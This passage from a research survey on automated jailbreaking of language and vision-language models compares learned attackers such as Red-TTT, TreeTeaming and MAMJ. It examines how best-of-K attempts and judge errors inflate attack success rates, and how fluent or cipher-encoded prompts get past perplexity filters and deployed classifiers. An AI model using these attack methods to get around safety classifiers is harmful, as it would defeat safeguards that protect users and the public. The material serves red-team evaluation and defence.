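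An evaluator using VERA-V would therefore have to train thousands of attackers to cover thousands of requests, although each attacker can then produce many prompts for its own request. In one test, the researchers trained attackers briefly and then had each write 100 prompts without further learning, with a success rate of 70%.

### Red-TTT: learning with a matched number of prompts

*Red-TTT* also trains a fresh set of weights for each request, but it uses only text. Its experiments, published in October 2026, give the clearest comparison between learning and repeated sampling. In the control, the same attacker writes 120 prompts per request without updating its weights. A request counts as a success if any prompt succeeds.

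The researchers tested three starting points, all built on Qwen2.5-7B: the plain model, the model with a published rewriting method called ReNeLLM, and Jailbreak-R1, a version that other researchers had already trained to write jailbreaks. These are average success rates over four targets, on 200 HarmBench requests:

| Starting attacker | One prompt | PAIR | TAP | 120 prompts, no learning | Red-TTT, 120 prompts |
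|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 5.5% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 38.1% | 57.3% |
| With ReNeLLM | 10.0% | 13.8% | 19.9% | 68.3% | 80.9% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 10.1% | 13.8% | 13.8% | 61.4% | 79.0% |

Learning raised the overall average from 55.9% to 72.4% and helped in all 12 combinations of attacker and target. Earlier training also helped, since Jailbreak-R1 did much better than the plain model with 120 prompts. But ReNeLLM, which uses no training, did even better on three of the four targets.

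PAIR and TAP did far worse than sampling without feedback, but these baselines may be unusually weak, so the result may not be strong evidence against refinement. TAP succeeded on 15% to 39% of requests against GPT-4.1 mini with 120 prompts, while Tan and colleagues got 67% with ten, using a larger attacker model and different requests. PAIR also guides its search with a different judge from the classifier that decides the final result, so it may have settled on prompts that the classifier rejected.

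The classifier's scores are also biased towards *Red-TTT*, because the attacker learns from a reward that includes the classifier's confidence. When Gemini 3 Flash judged replies to the plain model's prompts, the gain from learning shrank from 17–23 points to 3.5–13 points, depending on the target and the scoring rules. On gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the success rate after learning fell from 47.5% to 7.5% under Gemini's judging, even though it used the same scoring instructions. Learning still helped on every target.

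The budgets weren't fully equal either. The method uses the target's own rating of each reply to calculate part of the reward, which could double the number of calls to 240. The extra calls probably don't explain the whole gain, because on Llama-3-8B the unchanged plain model needed about 17 times as many prompts, or roughly 2,000, to match the learning attacker.

The gain depended on the details of training. On the same target, changing one design choice at a time lowered the success rate from 66% to between 46% and 56%, compared with 49% without learning. Training the attacker to raise its average score gave a success rate of only 50%. The full method gives most weight to the best prompts in each batch, which suits a task where one success is enough.

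### What carries over to new targets

The four methods produce different things that an attacker could reuse:

| Method | What it learns | Cost | What transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAMJ | Instructions and weights for all requests | Up to 8,772 trial attacks, then two rounds per request | The attacker, to new models and a new benchmark |
| TreeTeaming | Written strategies | Up to 15 strategies, with five attempts per request | A strategy, to older fixed attacks |
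| VERA-V | Weights for one request | New training for every request | Finished prompts, to other models |
| Red-TTT | Weights for one request | 120 prompts per request, plus scoring | Finished prompts, to other models |

MAMJ offers the strongest evidence that a trained attacker transfers to new targets. Its lead over IDEATOR was as large on Gemini and Seed 2.0 as on GPT-4o, the target used in training. This is an easier test than reusing a finished prompt on a new target, because the attacker can react to the target's first reply.

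Transfer to new requests is less certain. Cui and colleagues generated their training requests with the same procedure as MM-SafetyBench and removed only close matches to the test set, so MAMJ was trained and tested on similar kinds of requests. On 500 requests from SafeBench, which weren't used in training, MAMJ succeeded 87.8% of the time against GPT-4o, compared with 79.0% for IDEATOR. This 8.8-point lead was less than half its lead on MM-SafetyBench. IDEATOR's higher success rate on SafeBench left less room for improvement, but some of MAMJ's lead on MM-SafetyBench may have come from training on similar requests.

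Strategies written in words can be even easier to reuse. Li and colleagues added a pattern their search had found to two older fixed attacks. On GPT-4o, FigStep's success rate rose from 3.4% to 87.5%, and that of the MM-SafetyBench images rose from 4.9% to 86.0%. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both rose from under 1% to around 50%. Other attackers can copy such a pattern without repeating the search or training anything, so a developer can't rely on how hard it is to find as protection.

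Finished prompts transferred less reliably. VERA-V's prompts for Qwen2.5-VL-7B succeeded on 27.5% of requests against GPT-4o, compared with 67.8% when it trained on GPT-4o directly. Its prompts for GPT-4o succeeded on 66.5% of requests against Qwen2.5-VL-7B but only 25.0% against GPT-4o mini. The higher rate on Qwen2.5-VL-7B may be partly because prompts that work on a harder target also tend to work on an easier one, but that doesn't explain the low rate on GPT-4o mini. In *Red-TTT*, prompts written after learning transferred better than the control's in two of three tests and equally well in the third, which was from Llama-3-8B to gpt-oss-20b.

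## What an attack success rate measures

Many comparisons in the earlier sections were between attacks with different query budgets, judges or requests. These differences can change a success rate more than the choice of attack does. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates often don't support the conclusions researchers draw about which model is safer or which attack is stronger.

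### When two rates are comparable

A tester might run an attack on 100 requests and count the successes, but the resulting success rate is usually used as an estimate of something broader, such as how often the attack would work on harmful requests of that kind. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, such estimates can be compared only if they measure comparable quantities and each does so accurately.

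They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after two years, and 40% of patients on the old drug are alive after three. The gap doesn't show the new drug is better, no matter how many patients took part, because the two figures cover different periods.

What an attack success rate measures in a jailbreak test depends on what counts as a success, which requests the result should apply to, and the conditions the attacker works under, including the number of attempts and the rule for combining them into one result per request. The test set, like the judge, is only a proxy, and it can represent the full range of requests poorly.

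### How extra attempts raise the rate

One of their cases is a 2023 attack called Generation Exploitation, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings a model uses to pick its tokens. Its reported success rate against Llama-2-13B was 89%, compared with 31% for GCG, the gradient search described earlier. But Generation Exploitation collected 392 replies per request, eight under each of 49 settings, while GCG collected one. A scoring model then picked the most promising of the 392 for the judge.

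If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that all $K$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^K$. The best-of-K rate for that request is therefore

$$P(\text{at least one success in } K \text{ attempts}) = 1-(1-p)^K$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$, this comes to $1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$, so a request that the model answers once in a hundred tries will almost always count as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would also count GCG as successful if any of 392 prompts from its own search succeeded.

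For a whole test set, the best-of-K rate also depends on how the chance of success varies between requests. Suppose two models each answer 20% of harmful requests on the first try. One always answers the same 20 of 100 requests and never answers the rest, so its rate is still 20% after 49 tries. The other has a 20% chance of answering any request on each try, so its rate after 49 tries is above 99.9%.

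Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 replies per request from Llama-2-13B under each setting. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. Many requests became less likely to succeed at higher temperatures, but others went from almost no chance to a small one, and 49 attempts turned many of those small chances into successes.

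Researchers don't always make clear which rate they report. Some use "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one of several prompts works, and others use it for the success rate of the best single prompt. If three prompts each work on 30 out of 100 requests, with no overlap, the first definition gives 90% and the second gives 30%.

The number of attempts allowed can even reverse the ranking of two attacks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues compared a fixed prompt called DeepInception with an iterative rewriting attack on Vicuna-7B. DeepInception succeeded on 32% of requests with one reply per request, and the rewriting attack succeeded on 64% with up to 25. When each attack was allowed up to five replies, DeepInception's rate rose to 66% and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches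 to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal. The sizes of the gaps are also uncertain, because the comparison used 50 requests and no repeat runs.

A best-of-K rate is the right measure for an attacker who can keep trying, as in a refinement loop. Comparing it with a rate based on fewer attempts is misleading.

### Repeating the plain request

Attackers can also succeed more often by repeating a request unchanged. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks and sent each one to Llama-2-7B 50 times at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In the earlier comparison, which allowed about 50 attempts, the best jailbreak reached 88% on the same model and most of the others stayed below 60%. That comparison also reported a 31% success rate without a jailbreak, but it used only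 one reply per request.

The 83% and 88% come from different judges, although Chouldechova and colleagues expect those judges to agree on most replies. A temperature of 2.0 is also unusually high. Nguyen and colleagues therefore ran a similar test at 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. They sent 50 AdvBench requests to Llama-2-7B 100 times each. With one attempt, the success rate had been zero under all three of their judging methods. With 100 attempts, the rates were:

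| How they judged the replies | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase in the reply | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with written scoring instructions | 50% |
| Informal reading by one of the researchers | about 42% |

Some of the replies that avoided refusal phrases were incoherent text containing words from the request. The classifier comes from the same 2023 project as the one that produced the 83% figure, and here it gave nearly twice the rate of the informal reading, so the 83% may also be too high. But even 42% is a demanding baseline for an attack that gets 100 attempts, and almost any attack would look effective compared with the single-attempt rate of zero.

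### How judge errors change the rate

Suppose an attack truly succeeds on a share $a$ of requests, with one reply per request. The judge accepts some share of the real successes, its true-positive rate (TPR), and some share of the failures, its false-positive rate (FPR). The recorded successes come from both groups, so the expected measured rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{measured rate}] = \text{TPR} \times a + \text{FPR} \times (1-a)$$

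Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally safe systems. The attack truly succeeds half the time on each, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly, yet the measured success rates are 0.60 and 0.46. Those figures imply that the judge accepts 90% of successes and 30% of failures on one system, and 76% of successes and 16% of failures on the other. Testing more requests would measure this false 14-point gap more precisely but would not remove it.

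A tester who knows both error rates can solve the equation for $a$:

$$a = \frac{\text{measured rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

For the first system, this gives $(0.60-0.30)/(0.90-0.30) = 0.5$. The error rates have to come from the same target and attack, but Chouldechova and colleagues say jailbreak studies rarely check them for each target and attack.

Judges make different errors on different models. In one jailbreak study, both judges often misclassified a certain kind of harmless reply from Claude 2.1 as compliance, which seldom happened with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%. The two judges ranked the models in opposite order, so these results don't show which model was safer.

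The effect on a refinement loop can be just as large. Nguyen and colleagues ran PAIR with three threads of up to three rounds, then scored the results in three ways:

| How they judged the replies | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase | 88% | 96% | 90% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 60% | 44% | 34% |
| Qwen3-30B with written scoring instructions | 8% | 34% | 20% |

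PAIR appears either very effective or nearly useless against Llama-2-7B, depending on the row of the table. On Vicuna-7B, the Qwen3 judge scored 24% of plain requests as successes after a single attempt. PAIR's success rate was 34%, but it used up to nine prompts, so repeating the plain request as many times might have worked as well.

The gap was widest for an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. Its average success rate was the highest of the eight attacks when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success (96.0%), and the lowest under the Qwen3 judge (2.7%). The researchers read the 50 final replies from Vicuna-7B and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or answering it.

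### Loops that stop at the first judged success

A refinement loop gives the judge a new chance to make a mistake in every round, and the first false positive ends the search with a recorded success. Take a request on which the attack never truly succeeds, and suppose the judge wrongly accepts 3% of failed replies. If its errors are independent, the chance of a recorded success within 20 rounds is

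$$1-(1-0.03)^{20} \approx 0.46$$

About 46% of such requests would count as jailbroken. If the attack truly succeeded on 10% of all requests and the judge recognised every one of those, the measured rate would be about 51%. The error grows with the number of rounds:

| False-positive rate per round | 1 round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18.2% |
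| 3% | 3.0% | 14.1% | 26.3% | 45.6% |
| 5.8% | 5.8% | 25.8% | 45.0% | 69.7% |

The last row assumes a false-positive rate of 3%, the lowest that *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) found among six judges on one set of human-labelled replies. The lowest rate on a second set was 3.9%, so 3% is not a pessimistic assumption.

Independence is a stronger assumption. If the target gives the same short refusal in every round, the judge has no new chances to make a mistake, and a judge may make most of its mistakes on a few confusing requests. Either effect would slow the growth. However, the attacker is searching for replies with high scores, which could make errors more common in later rounds.

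A separate judge that scores only the final reply removes many of these errors, but only to the extent that the two judges make different mistakes. If the second judge wrongly accepted 6% of the false successes, the 46% would fall to about 3%. If it repeated three-quarters of the first judge's errors, 34% would remain. The corrected rate can also be too low, because when a loop stops on a false success, the attacker never sends the later prompts that might have worked.

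Optimising against a judge makes the problem worse because the attacker keeps whatever raises the score. In the captioning example, an attacker guided by a judge that only counted words would have learned to ask for lists. When true successes are rare, even an attacker that only samples will mostly find the judge's errors. If 1% of replies truly succeed and the judge accepts 90% of those and 3% of the rest, only about 23% of accepted replies are real successes.

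*Red-TTT* is a probable case of optimisation against a judge, since its lead over sampling shrank when another model judged the replies.

### How reliable current judges are

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the largest recent comparison of judges with human ratings. The researchers ran five attacks, including PAIR, on 100 HarmBench requests and four open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. A version of StrongREJECT, a widely used judge, flagged the replies that looked harmful. People then rated 6,642 of these from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers checked 90 ratings by hired labellers and agreed with 95% of them on whether the reply was harmful.

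The paper says 78% of the replies StrongREJECT flagged were harmful, but its counts of 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless replies give 22%. The counts are probably right, since the researchers could build a balanced sample of only 2,746 replies, half of them harmful. If so, almost four in five of the flagged replies were false positives.

Four other judges then rated the balanced sample, and their accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. The HarmBench classifier, which supplied many of the success rates in earlier sections, was right 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain requests and 58% of the time on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's replies to them. Moving the threshold didn't solve the problem. For one judge on Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was between 0.48 and 0.64, where 0.5 is chance.

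Using several judges didn't solve the problem either. On some requests, almost all the judges agreed on the wrong verdict. Three of the judges were 51% to 59% accurate overall, but only 17% to 30% accurate on replies that all the other judges had misjudged. A separate final judge may therefore make many of the same errors as the judge inside the loop.

But the "coin flip" in the title describes a difficult subset. One judge had already accepted every reply in the study, rightly or wrongly, and the sample contained none of the flat refusals that judges recognise easily. Judges that score replies much as StrongREJECT does would tend to accept most of these replies, and a judge that accepted everything would score exactly 50% on a balanced sample. The study is good evidence about replies that might end a refinement loop, but weaker evidence about replies in general.

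Mu got much better results with 400 human-labelled replies that included refusals. The HarmBench classifier agreed with the human labels on 88.3% of them, StrongREJECT on 89.5%, and JADES, which splits a request into parts and scores each one, on 92.3%. On a second set of 330 replies with no refusals, StrongREJECT agreed with the human labels on 93.0% and JADES on 95.2%.

A judge can have high accuracy and still produce a success rate that is far off. People had labelled only 73 of those 330 replies as successes, so a judge that rejected every reply would have been right 78% of the time. *JailMeter* (2026), which introduced this set, tested a judge from an earlier attack paper on it and reports 80.3% accuracy but only 53.5% precision, so nearly half of the successes the judge recorded were false. These figures imply that the judge accepted 116 replies, a success rate of 35%, compared with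 22% under the human labels.

A judge consists of a scoring method and the model that runs it, and the model matters as much as the method. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to run JADES and StrongREJECT on part of Mu's first set, leaving out the replies that people had called partial successes. Of the six methods compared, JADES had the lowest accuracy (81.3%) and StrongREJECT had the highest (92.0%). Mu had ranked JADES first using a Qwen model.

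Wu and colleagues were mainly interested in replies that sound right but are wrong. They took 154 replies in which a model had deliberately given a false answer to a harmful request instead of refusing. Five existing methods accepted between 57% and 96% of them, while Wu and colleagues' own method, SEAV, accepted 42.2%. SEAV breaks a reply into steps, checks each step by web search, checks that the order makes sense, and then scores the whole reply. Nobody verified that every reply was false, so some of the acceptances may have been correct.

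They also tested whether judges detect steps in the wrong order, using 137 harmless how-to guides. When they broke the order, StrongREJECT changed its verdict on only 1.5% of the guides it had first accepted, while SEAV did so on 61.0%. SEAV also changed its verdict on 9.6% when the new order was equally valid.

On three public datasets, SEAV rejected between 22.1% and 51.0% of the replies originally labeled as successes, and on a fourth it rejected none. The samples had only 49 to 77 replies each, and Wu and colleagues describe the rejections as disagreements with the labels, not proven errors. SEAV is also expensive, at about $200 for 1,000 replies, because it makes about eight model calls for each.

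The two studies define success differently. When a reply tries to help but its content is wrong, *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts it as harmful, while SEAV counts it as a failed jailbreak. The first definition suits a tester who wants to know whether the model refused, and the second suits one who wants to know whether the attacker gained anything. Wu and colleagues accept that for the most dangerous subjects, any reply other than a refusal is a safety failure, even if its content is wrong.

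### Correcting for false positives

*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes multiplying a measured success rate by the judge's precision. In its main example, an attack that samples up to 10,000 variations of each request goes from the highest success rate to the lowest after this correction. The correction removes false successes but doesn't add back the real ones the judge missed, so it gives $\text{TPR} \times a$ instead of the true success rate $a$.

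The researchers also recommend collecting several accepted replies per request instead of stopping at the first. If the precision is 22%, ten independent accepted replies have a 92% chance of including at least one real one. But if the target never truly answers a request, all ten will be false. The extra replies are most useful when a person reads them.

The study provides less evidence that optimisation itself increases judge errors. Human ratings of harm stayed roughly flat as the attacks progressed, which is consistent with the attacks exploiting the judge. However, the judges' scores didn't rise consistently either, and the researchers acknowledge that their initial filter probably removed most early refusals. They also class PAIR among the attacks that don't depend on a judge, but their own description of PAIR includes feedback from one, so refinement loops belong with the attacks that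 could exploit the judge.

### The no-attack rate, scenario by scenario

A success rate also needs a no-attack rate beside it, and an average over a whole benchmark can be too coarse. BAP raised the average success rate on MiniGPT-4 by about 31 points, but the results from Ying and colleagues for the 13 scenarios fall into two very different groups:

| Scenarios | No attack | Related image with typed phrase | BAP |
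|---|---|---|---|
| Political lobbying, legal opinion, financial advice, health consultation, government decisions | 88.8% | 91.5% | 92.3% |
| The other eight | 5.3% | 20.4% | 53.1% |
| All 13 | 37.4% | 47.8% | 68.2% |

In the first five scenarios, the model refused almost no requests even without an attack, and BAP added 3.5 points. In the other eight, BAP made success ten times as likely. Averaging across all thirteen makes the unattacked model look far less protected against plainly harmful requests than it was, and understates how much BAP weakened that protection. More than half of BAP's 68.2% average success rate comes from the first five scenarios.

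BAP's lead over the fixed images also varies with this split, averaging 20 points overall but 33 points in the eight scenarios and less than one point in the other five.

BAP had up to five rounds, while the no-attack figures appear to come from one attempt. The best-of-K formula gives an upper bound on the effect of extra attempts, because for a given average chance of success, repetition helps most when every request has the same chance. If each plain request in the eight scenarios had a 5.3% chance, five attempts would succeed on about 24% of them. Repetition alone therefore can't explain BAP's 53.1%, provided the judging was accurate.

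A high no-attack rate may mean that a model is unsafe or that the requests aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities from the earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks. Attacks in that category had succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They judged that answering one request would clearly have broken the OpenAI policy probably in force at the time, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Many asked only whether the model was able to do something. The high success rate was therefore poor evidence that the models had broken the rules.

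For the same reason, rates for different topics within a benchmark may not be comparable. Nobody calibrates the requests for difficulty, so one topic may have mild ones and another extreme ones.

### What a single success proves

Red teaming, however, often aims to find a weakness rather than measure how common it is, and one confirmed harmful reply proves that the weakness exists. A developer can start fixing it without knowing whether the attack works on 20% of requests or 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues agree, and exclude this kind of testing from their argument.

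Someone has to read the reply before it counts as proof, though, because a reply that a model judge accepts at the end of a long loop may well be a false positive. Even a confirmed success doesn't show which of two attacks is stronger, whether a new model is safer than the old one, or whether a defence helped, because those claims are about rates.

A refusal is even weaker evidence than a success, since repeating the plain requests produced extra successes. Nguyen and colleagues offer the hypothesis that safety training may make harmful replies rare without ruling them out. They don't claim more because some of the extra successes could be judging errors.

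### What a comparable report must state

The recommendations from Chouldechova and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues overlap. Together with the calculations above, they lead to the following requirements:

- **Success criterion.** The report says in words what counts as a success, including whether a willing but incorrect answer does, and gives any score threshold.
- **Requests.** It identifies the requests and how the testers chose them, and gives success rates and no-attack rates for each category.
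- **Attempts.** It gives the maximum number of queries per request, the number of threads and rounds, the stopping rule, and the way the attempts become one result. Queries used to train the attacker and calls to other models appear separately.
- **Target.** It names the exact model version, temperature, system instructions and any filters.
- **Plain requests.** It includes a test of unchanged requests with the same settings and the same number of attempts as the attack.
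- **Judge.** It names the judging method, the model behind it and its instructions, and says whether the same judge guided the attack. It gives true-positive and false-positive rates against human labels for each target and each attack.
- **Budget curve.** It shows how success grows with the number of attempts, so that readers can compare attacks at the same budget.
- **Uncertainty.** It reports the variation between complete runs. With 100 requests and a success rate near 50%, chance alone gives a margin of about 10 points either way.

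Testers should also keep every prompt, reply and verdict. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the records from earlier studies weren't detailed enough to reanalyse.

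## Prompt quality and how it is measured

Two attacks with the same success rate can produce very different prompts. One may produce plain sentences that preserve the original request, while the other produces garbled text, or readable text that asks for something milder. Researchers use "prompt quality" for at least four properties: fluency, intent preservation, how hard the prompt is for a filter to detect, and how much the prompts in a set differ. Prompts can do well on one of these and badly on the rest.

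### Fluency

The usual measure of fluency is perplexity, which is how improbable a language model finds the text. The model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a prompt of $N$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(w_n \mid w_1, \dots, w_{n-1})\right)$$

If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Ordinary prose scores low and random characters score high.

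The score depends on the model used to compute it. A correct sentence in a language that is rare in the model's training data can score worse than dull nonsense in English. Repetition can make a useless prompt look fluent, because after the same word has appeared five times, the model gives it a high probability of appearing again. *LatentBreak* (2025) uses a model to check each rewritten prompt, and one of the rules is to reject needless repetition.

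Perplexity is also an average, so a short strange passage can have little effect on the score of a long, otherwise ordinary prompt. If 95 tokens in a 100-token prompt each have a probability of 1/20 and the other five each have a probability of 1/10,000, the perplexity is about 27, compared with 20 if all 100 tokens had a probability of 1/20.

### Intent preservation

A cheap way to check whether a rewrite still makes the original request is embedding similarity. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

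$$\text{sim}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

A similarity score near 1 means that two texts are about similar things, but they may not be the same request. For example, "List cake ingredients" and "Do not list cake ingredients" share nearly all their words but are opposite instructions. A request may also score low when compared with a long story that contains it.

Some attack papers instead have a language model compare the two prompts, but their rules differ. *LatentBreak* treats an added negation as a change of intent. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) requires the rewrite to keep the original's main nouns and actions but lets background details change. *DARWIN* (2026) is stricter. It requires every essential part to remain, including constraints, and counts a partial or unclear match as a failure. Under its instructions, shared topics or keywords are not proof of a match.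 A rewrite of the earlier captioning request that dropped the words "exactly twelve" would fail under *DARWIN*'s rule but could pass under *Jailbreak-R1*'s. The two judges' preservation rates therefore aren't comparable.

Intent can drift over several rounds without any single rewrite looking wrong. Suppose a target model refuses to do arithmetic, and the request is to work out how much a baker takes in from selling 12 loaves at £3 each and 8 loaves at £2 each. The answer is £52.

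| Prompt | Reply | Answers this prompt? | Answers the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original request | A refusal | No | No |
| How does a baker work out the day's takings? | Multiply each price by the number sold, then add the results. | Yes | No |
| In a story, a baker sells 12 loaves at £3. How much does he take? | £36 | Yes | No |
| In a story, a baker sells 12 loaves at £3 and 8 at £2. How much does he take? | £50 | Tries, but the sum is wrong | Tries, but the sum is wrong |

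The model answers the question about how bakers work out their takings because the request for a calculation is gone. The question is fluent and on topic, so perplexity and embedding similarity would give little warning that the attacker has gained nothing. To detect this, a judge has to score the reply against the original request.

Some recent attacks build this check into their scoring. *SEMA* (2026) trains an attacker for multi-turn conversations and rewards it based on how well the target's last reply matches the original request and how risky and detailed that reply is. Tan and colleagues' judge has a separate category for replies that answer a different, harmless question. Its relevance scale gives one point out of three to a reply that stays on topic but covers only a harmless side of it, such as its history.

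TAP checks each prompt before sending it to the target, which saves queries. The reply still needs checking, because the target may give a harmless answer to a prompt that kept the original intent.

### Detection by a filter

How easily a filter detects a prompt depends on the filter as much as on the prompt. Detectability is measured as the share of attack prompts that a named filter blocks. This figure means little without the share of legitimate prompts that the same filter blocks, because a filter that blocked everything would have a perfect detection rate.

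In October 2026, Tan and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on the prompts that PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN-Turbo and JSB had written for Qwen2.5-7B in their ten-query comparison. The filter used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to calculate each prompt's perplexity, and blocked any prompt with a higher perplexity than the most improbable of the original AdvBench requests. The filter did not change any of the four methods' success rates.

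This result arises mostly because a language model writes the attack prompts. It builds a sentence from tokens to which it assigns high probability, and another language model trained on similar text will usually assign them high probability too, which gives the prompt low perplexity. The attackers in this test didn't have to adapt to the filter, which Tan and colleagues applied only to the finished prompts.

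The threshold also made the test easy to pass. Short texts tend to have high perplexity because a model has little context for predicting the first few words. Plain requests are short, and the limit was set at the highest perplexity among them, so longer prompts could easily stay below it. A lower limit might have stopped some attacks, but it would also have blocked some plainly worded requests and presumably some ordinary users' questions.

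A filter that responds to meaning can still detect fluent prompts. When Llama Guard screened the same prompts, JSB's success rate fell from 86% to 47% and AutoDAN-Turbo's from 45% to 10%. Unreadable text can also go undetected. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models, 19 of which put the text into a cipher. Most of the 28 almost never got past Anthropic's deployed classifier, but some complex ciphers did so 52% to 92% of the time. GPT-2 would assign a very low probability to a prompt in cipher, so a perplexity filter might have caught what the classifier missed.

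### Diversity

Li and colleagues measured the diversity of the prompts produced by TreeTeaming, their search over written strategies. They scored text diversity as 1 minus the average Self-BLEU, which measures how much wording each prompt shares with the others. For images, they used 1 minus the average similarity between embeddings produced by the CLIP model. They also used classifiers to flag unsafe content in the text and images separately.

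| Attack | Text diversity | Image diversity | Text flagged | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 0.00 | 0.075 | 0.0% | 60.5% |
| MM-SafetyBench images | 0.34 | 0.464 | 36.3% | 78.8% |
| HADES | 0.47 | 0.386 | 91.5% | 97.6% |
| Trust-VLM | 0.88 | 0.500 | 11.7% | 51.0% |
| TreeTeaming | 0.83 | 0.641 | 6.6% | 9.9% |

TreeTeaming's test cases had the most varied images. Li and colleagues conclude that these test cases are the most diverse overall, although Trust-VLM, an earlier refinement attack, scored higher on text diversity. The Trust-VLM figures come from that attack's own paper because its code wasn't available.

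Two prompts can exploit the same weakness without sharing any phrases, and Self-BLEU would count them as different. Li and colleagues therefore also compared the strategies, using embeddings of each strategy's name and prompt. A set of 15 TreeTeaming strategies was up to 7.2% more spread out than a set of 15 published attacks. In sets of five, some of TreeTeaming's were slightly less spread out than the published ones.

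Replacing the tree with an unsorted list made the strategies less evenly spread, lowering the evenness score from 2.705 to 2.538 on GPT-4o and by a little over 0.1 on two other targets. On Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the list reduced attack success by less than two points, so the success rate alone would not have shown most of the loss in variety. These variety scores describe how strategies are worded and may not match the number of separate weaknesses in the target.

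The number of distinct weaknesses a search finds matters more to a defender than the number of successful prompts. Suppose one search finds 90 successful prompts that all exploit the same weakness, and another finds 20 that exploit five weaknesses, including that one. A single repair could stop all 90 prompts from the first search, but the developer would still not know about the other four weaknesses. Adding 90 near-copies to the safety training data may also teach the model to refuse only a particular wording, so that a new wording could still exploit the weakness.

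TreeTeaming's transfer tests show that blocking individual prompts may help little. Prompts developed on DeepSeek-VL succeeded on only 18.8% of requests against GPT-4o. When the attacker kept the strategies from DeepSeek-VL but wrote new prompts for GPT-4o, the rate was 81.6%. With Qwen2.5-VL as the source model, the rates were 29.4% and 82.8%. Some of the gap comes from the extra attempts the attacker got while refining the new prompts against GPT-4o. Even so, blocking every collected prompt would have left the attacker with usable strategies.

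### How the properties conflict

A prompt can easily get past a filter if it no longer asks for anything harmful, so a low flag rate is impressive only if the prompts have kept their intent. TreeTeaming's results leave this uncertain. Its consistency checker compares each image-text pair with the strategy it was meant to carry out, but doesn't receive the original request. Its judge classifies replies by whether they are safe, not by whether they answer the request. FigStep's row in the table shows another problem, because its text is a fixed, harmless sentence that a text-only filter would pass every time. Scoring the text and image separately can also miss harm that appears only when a reader combines them.

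The checker's results show that attacks succeed less often when they drift from their strategy. Without the checker, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 78.8% of the time, but the samples it would have rejected succeeded only 14.6% of the time. With it, the overall rate was 87.6%. Li and colleagues report that the checker has 91.9% precision and 98.3% recall, based on one person's labels for 200 samples. Those figures measure how well it recognises samples that follow the strategy, and it caught only 12 of the 27 that didn't.

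Optimising for fluency can also weaken intent preservation. Exact quantities, names and conditions are hard to predict, so they raise perplexity, and an attacker that tries to lower it may leave them out. In the bakery example, the question without numbers would probably have the lowest perplexity. Diversity carries a similar risk, since an attacker that must make each prompt different from the last has more chances to lose part of the request.

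### Whether the reply is useful

The last bakery prompt fully preserved the intent of the request but got a wrong, useless answer. Evaluators therefore have to measure intent preservation and the usefulness of the reply separately.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a judge for the reply. It reads the original request and the reply, and calculates

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

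where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A willing but empty reply scores 0, the same as a refusal. Across 1,361 replies, the average score was within 0.012 of the human ratings, while a search for refusal phrases overshot them by 0.484.

Souly and colleagues suspected that many jailbreaks make a model more willing to answer but less able to answer well. To test this, they applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, so any difference in its scores had to come from ability. They also gave GPT-4o 171 harmless multiple-choice questions with the jailbreaks applied. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to produce worse answers. They name PAIR as one of the few jailbreaks effective at getting useful replies.

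Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, reached a much less favourable result for PAIR, using questions with known answers. They made models refuse harmless mathematics and multiple-choice biology questions, either by instruction or by fine-tuning, and then attacked those refusals. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they replaced the nouns in school mathematics problems with alarming ones and kept the numbers, so that the model's existing safety training caused the refusals. The jailbreak tax is the share of accuracy lost:

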